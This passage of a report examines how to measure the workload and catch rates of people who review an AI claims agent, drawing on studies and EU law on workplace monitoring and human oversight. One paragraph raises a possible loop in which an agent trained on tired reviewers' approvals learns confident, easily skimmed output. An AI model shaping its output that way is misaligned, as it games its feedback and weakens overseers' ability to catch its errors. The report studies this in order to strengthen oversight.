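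Measures of awareness also gave conflicting results. Aviators scored higher on comprehension when handoffs were voluntary than when they were forced (about 0.84 versus 0.64 out of 1), but lower on perception (0.56 versus 0.64). Their ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly. One comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated, which is easier to answer for someone who switched the automation on.

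Vogl and colleagues assessed trust mainly by where aviators looked. While fuel management was automated, aviators spent about 13% of their looking time on it after voluntary handoffs and 26% after forced ones. The researchers interpret the lower figure as a sign of greater trust, and regard gaze as more sensitive than the questionnaire. The result only just reached significance (p = .049), and aviators who had chosen when to automate a task may have had less need to check what was happening.

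Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs and opaque displays as the default. Several kinds of measure (communications scores, comprehension and gaze) support voluntary handoffs. The evidence for opaque displays is weaker, because comprehension was somewhat better with them but the published averages for multitasking, monitoring and anticipation were all better with the transparent display.

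## Choosing a set of measures and acting on it

An office doesn't need every measure it has reason to believe. Each one takes up reviewers' time or intrudes on them, and a manager with a dozen measures can nearly always find one that has improved. A measure is worth collecting only if some result would change what the office does. The four uses of load measures lead to different decisions, so each needs its own set:

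| Use | Smallest set | Worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two agents | Minutes of human work per finished claim, at the same quality of result | Workload ratings, if the minutes are close |
| Deciding how many agents one person can run | Minutes of attention per agent and catch rate, both measured while the person runs that many | How long agents wait for the person |
| Warning of overload | An effort rating after every twentieth file, compared with the reviewer's own baseline | A sensor, if it clearly improves on the ratings |
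| Showing that oversight works | Catch rate, needless override rate, and accuracy on files decided without the agent | Trust ratings, to look for reasons |

In the first row, the office can use the review rate instead of minutes if all files take about the same time. Trust ratings appear only as an extra, because none of the four decisions depends directly on what reviewers think of the agent.

An office that wants warnings without interrupting people or attaching sensors to them could estimate load from the work itself. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for submarine crews who review AI-generated security alerts. For example, it classes load as high if the vessel is tracking more than 15 contacts or has made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. A claims office could use the length of the queue and the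 share of appeals in it. These figures would measure the demand on reviewers but not their strain. Conklin and colleagues describe the link between such records and the quality of human review as a hypothesis, which they have not yet tested.

Their software would also hold back low-value alerts when the load is high, so they require it to keep every hidden alert for later audit and to send people a sample for compulsory review. Without these safeguards, nobody would know whether the software was hiding important alerts.

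*Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues, 2024) can help with choosing between existing trust measures. Research scientists rated the quality of the evidence for each measure, and military pilots rated how well it would suit their work. The review recommended 28 measures, recommended 23 with caution and rejected 6. These are expert judgements, and the review calls for tests of how the measures perform in operation. The claims office could easily divide the work in the same way, with an analyst judging the evidence and reviewers judging what they could tolerate at their desks.

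### Using interaction records

Most of the evidence about whether oversight works can come from records of individual decisions. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) proposes evaluating people and AI systems together using four facts about each case: the person's first decision, the AI's answer, the final decision and the right answer. Confidence ratings and timestamps are also useful. Lee's measures cover the quality of decisions, how people used the AI, what harm followed, and how these change with experience.

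Three of the measures separate reviewers A and B, who each decided 200 files with an agent that was right on 180 of them:

- **Gain over the AI** is the accuracy of the final decisions minus the AI's own accuracy. It is +2 percentage points for A (92% against 90%) and −6 points for B.
- **Regret** is the share of cases that ended wrongly although either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right. It is 5.5% for A and 13.5% for B.
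- **Reliance slope** is how often the person accepts right answers minus how often they accept wrong ones. It is 56 points for A (96% minus 40%) and 11 points for B (91% minus 80%).

When the only choices are to pay or refuse, the reliance slope equals the catch rate minus the needless override rate. An office that already has those two rates can calculate the slope without asking reviewers to decide each file before they see the agent's answer.

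Two of Lee's other measures, "AI-harm" and "changed to wrong", belong to different families, but both formulas count the cases where a right first decision became a wrong final one. They also count every such change as caused by the AI, although a reviewer may have changed their mind after rereading the file.

Lee's framework also links each measure to a response. If people often accept wrong answers, the organisation can have them practise on past failures, or mark the kinds of case where nobody should rely on the AI. If people override the AI late, it can simplify the controls. Lee describes the framework as a starting point that needs validation in each field, and has not tested whether these responses work.

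### Eight weeks in the claims office

Suppose the claims office introduces a new agent and compares the first week with the eighth. The figures are invented, and counts are per 1,000 claims.

| | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 80 | 40 |
| Median review time | 90 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Workload score (0 to 100) | 62 | 48 |
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Agent's errors | 100 | 90 |
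| Errors caught | 70 | 36 |
| **Errors missed** | **30** | **54** |
| Right decisions overturned | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 40 | 58 |

The number of errors that reach customers unnoticed has risen from 30 to 54, but a dashboard with only the first four rows would show a success. In those rows, reviewers override the agent half as often, work more than twice as fast, find the job easier and trust the agent more. The fall in workload is probably real, since 14 points is more than the smallest detectable change for a team of four.

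The agent made slightly fewer errors, but that explains only 7 of the fall of 40 overrides. Another 27 came from reviewers catching a smaller share of the errors, and 6 from reviewers overturning fewer correct decisions. If the catch rate had stayed at 70%, reviewers would have missed 27 errors in week 8, half as many as they actually missed.

Some measures of quality would not have revealed the problem either. The share of overrides that were right rose from 87.5% to 90%, so an audit of overridden claims alone would have made reviewers look more discerning. Lee's near-miss rate counts high-risk cases in which the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. If high-risk errors followed the same pattern as the rest, this rate would have roughly halved, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for a gain in safety.

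The reviewers are still useful in week 8. The office gets 94.2% of claims right, compared with 91% for the agent alone. Per 1,000 claims, it makes 18 more wrong decisions than in week 1 but saves about 14 hours, if average review times are close to the medians. The office might accept that trade-off for broken windows but not for house fires. A manager with only the load dashboard would not know about the extra errors.

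The share of accepted claims that are wrong rose from 3.3% to 5.6%. The office would have to decide about 1,200 accepted claims again from each of the two weeks to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise of that size. At 90 seconds a claim, that is 30 hours of an experienced colleague's time per week audited. Using seeded errors would require much less work, because a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 40% is easier to detect. About 40 seeded errors in each week would be enough, as long as they are as hard to spot as the agent's real errors.

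### Why load falls

Thinner checking was the main cause here, but the same dashboard could have had happier explanations. Each has its own test:

| Cause of the fall in load | How to identify it |
|---|---|
| The system is better | Run the old and new versions on one fixed set of files with known answers |
| The cases are easier | Run the old version on the new files and see whether it also makes fewer errors |
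| People are checking less | Compare catch rates on seeded errors of equal difficulty |
| The work has moved to someone else | Add up the minutes per finished claim across every team, including appeals and engineering |

For example, if the week 1 version of the agent also gets 90 of every 1,000 week 8 files wrong, the files have become easier and the agent hasn't improved. The load will return when harder files arrive after a storm.

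Work that moves to other people is easy to miss, because the team that used to do it usually keeps the records. Reviewers may pass doubtful files to a senior colleague, or engineers may spend time writing rules for the agent. Customers also do some of the work when they have to contest a wrong refusal. If half of the 18 additional wrong decisions led to appeals that took 40 minutes each, the appeals team would spend 6 hours on them, more than two fifths of the time the reviewers saved.

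Reviewers also get faster with practice. If practice is the cause, their catch rate should hold steady or rise as their review time falls. Several causes can operate at once, so the office should run all four tests before settling on an explanation.

The right response depends on the cause. A better agent may justify giving each reviewer more claims, but easier claims justify it only for as long as they last. If people are checking less, a longer queue would probably make matters worse, and the office should look at shift lengths, the screen and the kinds of error that reviewers miss.

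A manager who sees only the dashboard may also want to let the agent pay claims without review. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue, as a rule of thumb rather than a certified test, that organisations should widen what an agent may do only where evidence shows that people can detect failures, recover from them and keep control. They add that having a takeover button does not prove effective control. By their rule, the office should not widen the agent's powers in week 8, because its reviewers have become worse at detecting failures.

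### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose the claims office tells its managers to keep overrides below 40 per 1,000 claims. They can do this most easily by making overriding awkward. Approving a claim would take one click, while overriding would take four minutes and require a written reason and a manager's signature.

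If reviewers must also finish 40 files an hour, they have 90 seconds for each, and one override takes nearly three files' worth of time. They can meet the quota by approving decisions they doubt. The override count then falls and the agent looks better, without anyone falsifying a record.

Lee recommends that the organisation make justified overrides easier and instead ask for a reason or a second check when someone accepts the AI's answer in a high-risk case. The claims office can find out whether its own process makes overriding harder than accepting by timing how long an override takes once a reviewer has decided to make it.

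Reviewers can game other targets too. If they have a minimum review time, they can leave a file open while they do something else. If their pay depends on catching seeded errors, they have a reason to warn one another about them. They can meet a minimum override rate by overturning correct decisions.

Documented cases of quotas distorting overseers' behavior are harder to find than warnings about it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises Goodhart's law as a risk of monitoring overseers but gives no example of a workplace where this happened. California's disengagement reports gave companies a similar incentive to have test drivers wait longer before taking over, but the published figures don't establish that any company did so.

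An AI agent can also adapt to a target. Developers often judge agents partly by how often users approve or reject their work, and some train models on human feedback. Tired reviewers may approve whatever reads fluently. If developers treat those approvals as successes, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review less likely. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not demonstrate it in a deployed system.

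Its remedies are to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and to avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. The claims office could also report catch rates for teams instead of individuals and leave those rates out of pay decisions.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The reviewers' falling catch rate could have a deeper cause than haste. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. It builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system does more, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Someone overseeing an agent that rarely needs correction has little to do but approve,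 and loses alertness and skill.

The first part of this argument is well supported. Decades of research on automation show that people monitor reliable systems poorly, and the paper cites developers who felt distant from the code they had to review. The evidence for lasting decline is weaker. Much of it concerns people who use AI to write or learn, not people whose job is to check it. In one study the paper cites, people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity, but this may only show that they put less effort into that essay, not that they had become less able to write one.

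Oversight can also build skill when people find out how well they did. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught far more defects in the second round, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. A claims reviewer who never learns which errors got through doesn't get this chance to improve.

The claims office can tell several kinds of decline apart by having reviewers decide a batch of files without the agent in week 1 and again in week 8. If they do as well as before, they still have the skill but are not using it when the agent is there. If they do worse even when rested, they may be losing the skill. If they do badly only at the end of a shift, fatigue is more likely the cause. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular unaided work to preserve skills, so the exercise can also help maintain the skills it tests.

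The paper answers several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but people may well adapt anyway, and it is an open question whether they will do so by checking better or by checking less.

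The paper also argues that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because explanations can raise trust when they shouldn't and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. It rejects the objection that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

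To detect decline early, the paper proposes monitoring how people oversee. Most of the warning signs it suggests could also have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers have learned the work |
| Review time does not rise for more complex work | The screen makes complex files quick to check |
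| Reviewers disagree with the agent less and less | The agent has improved |
| Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise | The file already contains it |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | A single miss may be chance |

The first four signs are therefore reasons to investigate, and planted errors are the most direct test. The paper suggests that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. An office would have to set that trigger carefully, because a reviewer who catches 70% of errors will miss at least one of ten planted errors 97% of the time. If every miss led to retraining, good reviewers would be retrained almost constantly.

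The paper also proposes checking whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire, for instance by becoming more confident or easier to skim. This would be a way to look for the training loop described above, but the idea is new and untested.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that these measures are workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff. Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts don't require this data. They also work when reviewers can't tell that their own judgement is getting worse, so they are a sensible place to start.

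### Legal limits on monitoring workers

European Union law restricts which sensors an employer may use. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines biometric data as data from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it that month. The guidelines are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

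Fatigue detection falls outside the prohibition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says the Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The narrow medical and safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, and the guidelines exclude general stress monitoring from it. An AI system that detects burnout or depression at work remains prohibited, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025).

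For the claims office, these rules would probably apply as follows:

| Monitoring | Position under the prohibition |
|---|---|
| Reviewers rate their own effort | Allowed, since it uses no biometric data |
| An AI system detects drowsiness from eye closures | Allowed, since fatigue is a physical state |
| An AI system detects stress from heart rate | Prohibited |
| An AI system infers frustration from typing rhythm | Prohibited |
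| An AI system infers trust from skin conductance | Probably prohibited |
| An AI system estimates mental effort from pupil size | Unclear |

HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines cover inferring emotions from keystrokes, which is the basis for the typing example. An office that logs keystrokes to measure editing effort should therefore not use them to estimate mood. Inferring trust is also a risk, because the guidelines treat attitudes as equivalent to emotions and researchers define trust as an attitude.

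The Act does not include mental effort in its list of emotions, such as anger and satisfaction, or in its examples of physical states. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that emotions and states such as fatigue are hard to tell apart. They are even harder to tell apart with sensors, because heart rate and pupil size respond to stress as well as effort. A product that claims to measure workload may be detecting stress.

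Monitoring that the AI Act allows must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing health data unless one of its exceptions applies. A recording of someone's heartbeat can reveal an irregular rhythm, so the office should expect to treat it as health data. Consent is a doubtful basis, because staff may not feel free to refuse their employer. The office also can't collect data for safety and then reuse it to judge performance.

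Employers faced such limits before the AI Act. In a 2022 case, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded voices, and ordered the bank to stop. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, but said that employees' interests had to be weighed separately because of their subordinate position.

### The legal duty to oversee

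The AI Act also requires the oversight that this monitoring is meant to support. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

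The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Before using such a system, employers must tell the workers it will affect.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as certain systems for hiring and credit. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

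Whether the claims agent counts as high-risk depends on its purpose and how the office uses it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises organisations to write down and approve their reasoning on this. It also warns that an organisational chart is not enough to document human oversight.

Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum catch rate or maximum workload, so an office has to decide what evidence of effective oversight to keep. The law firm DLA Piper advises recording and analysing overrides, and using patterns of disagreement to improve training and the system. A record of overrides would leave out the 54 errors that reviewers missed in week 8, so the office should also keep the results of its seeded errors and audits.
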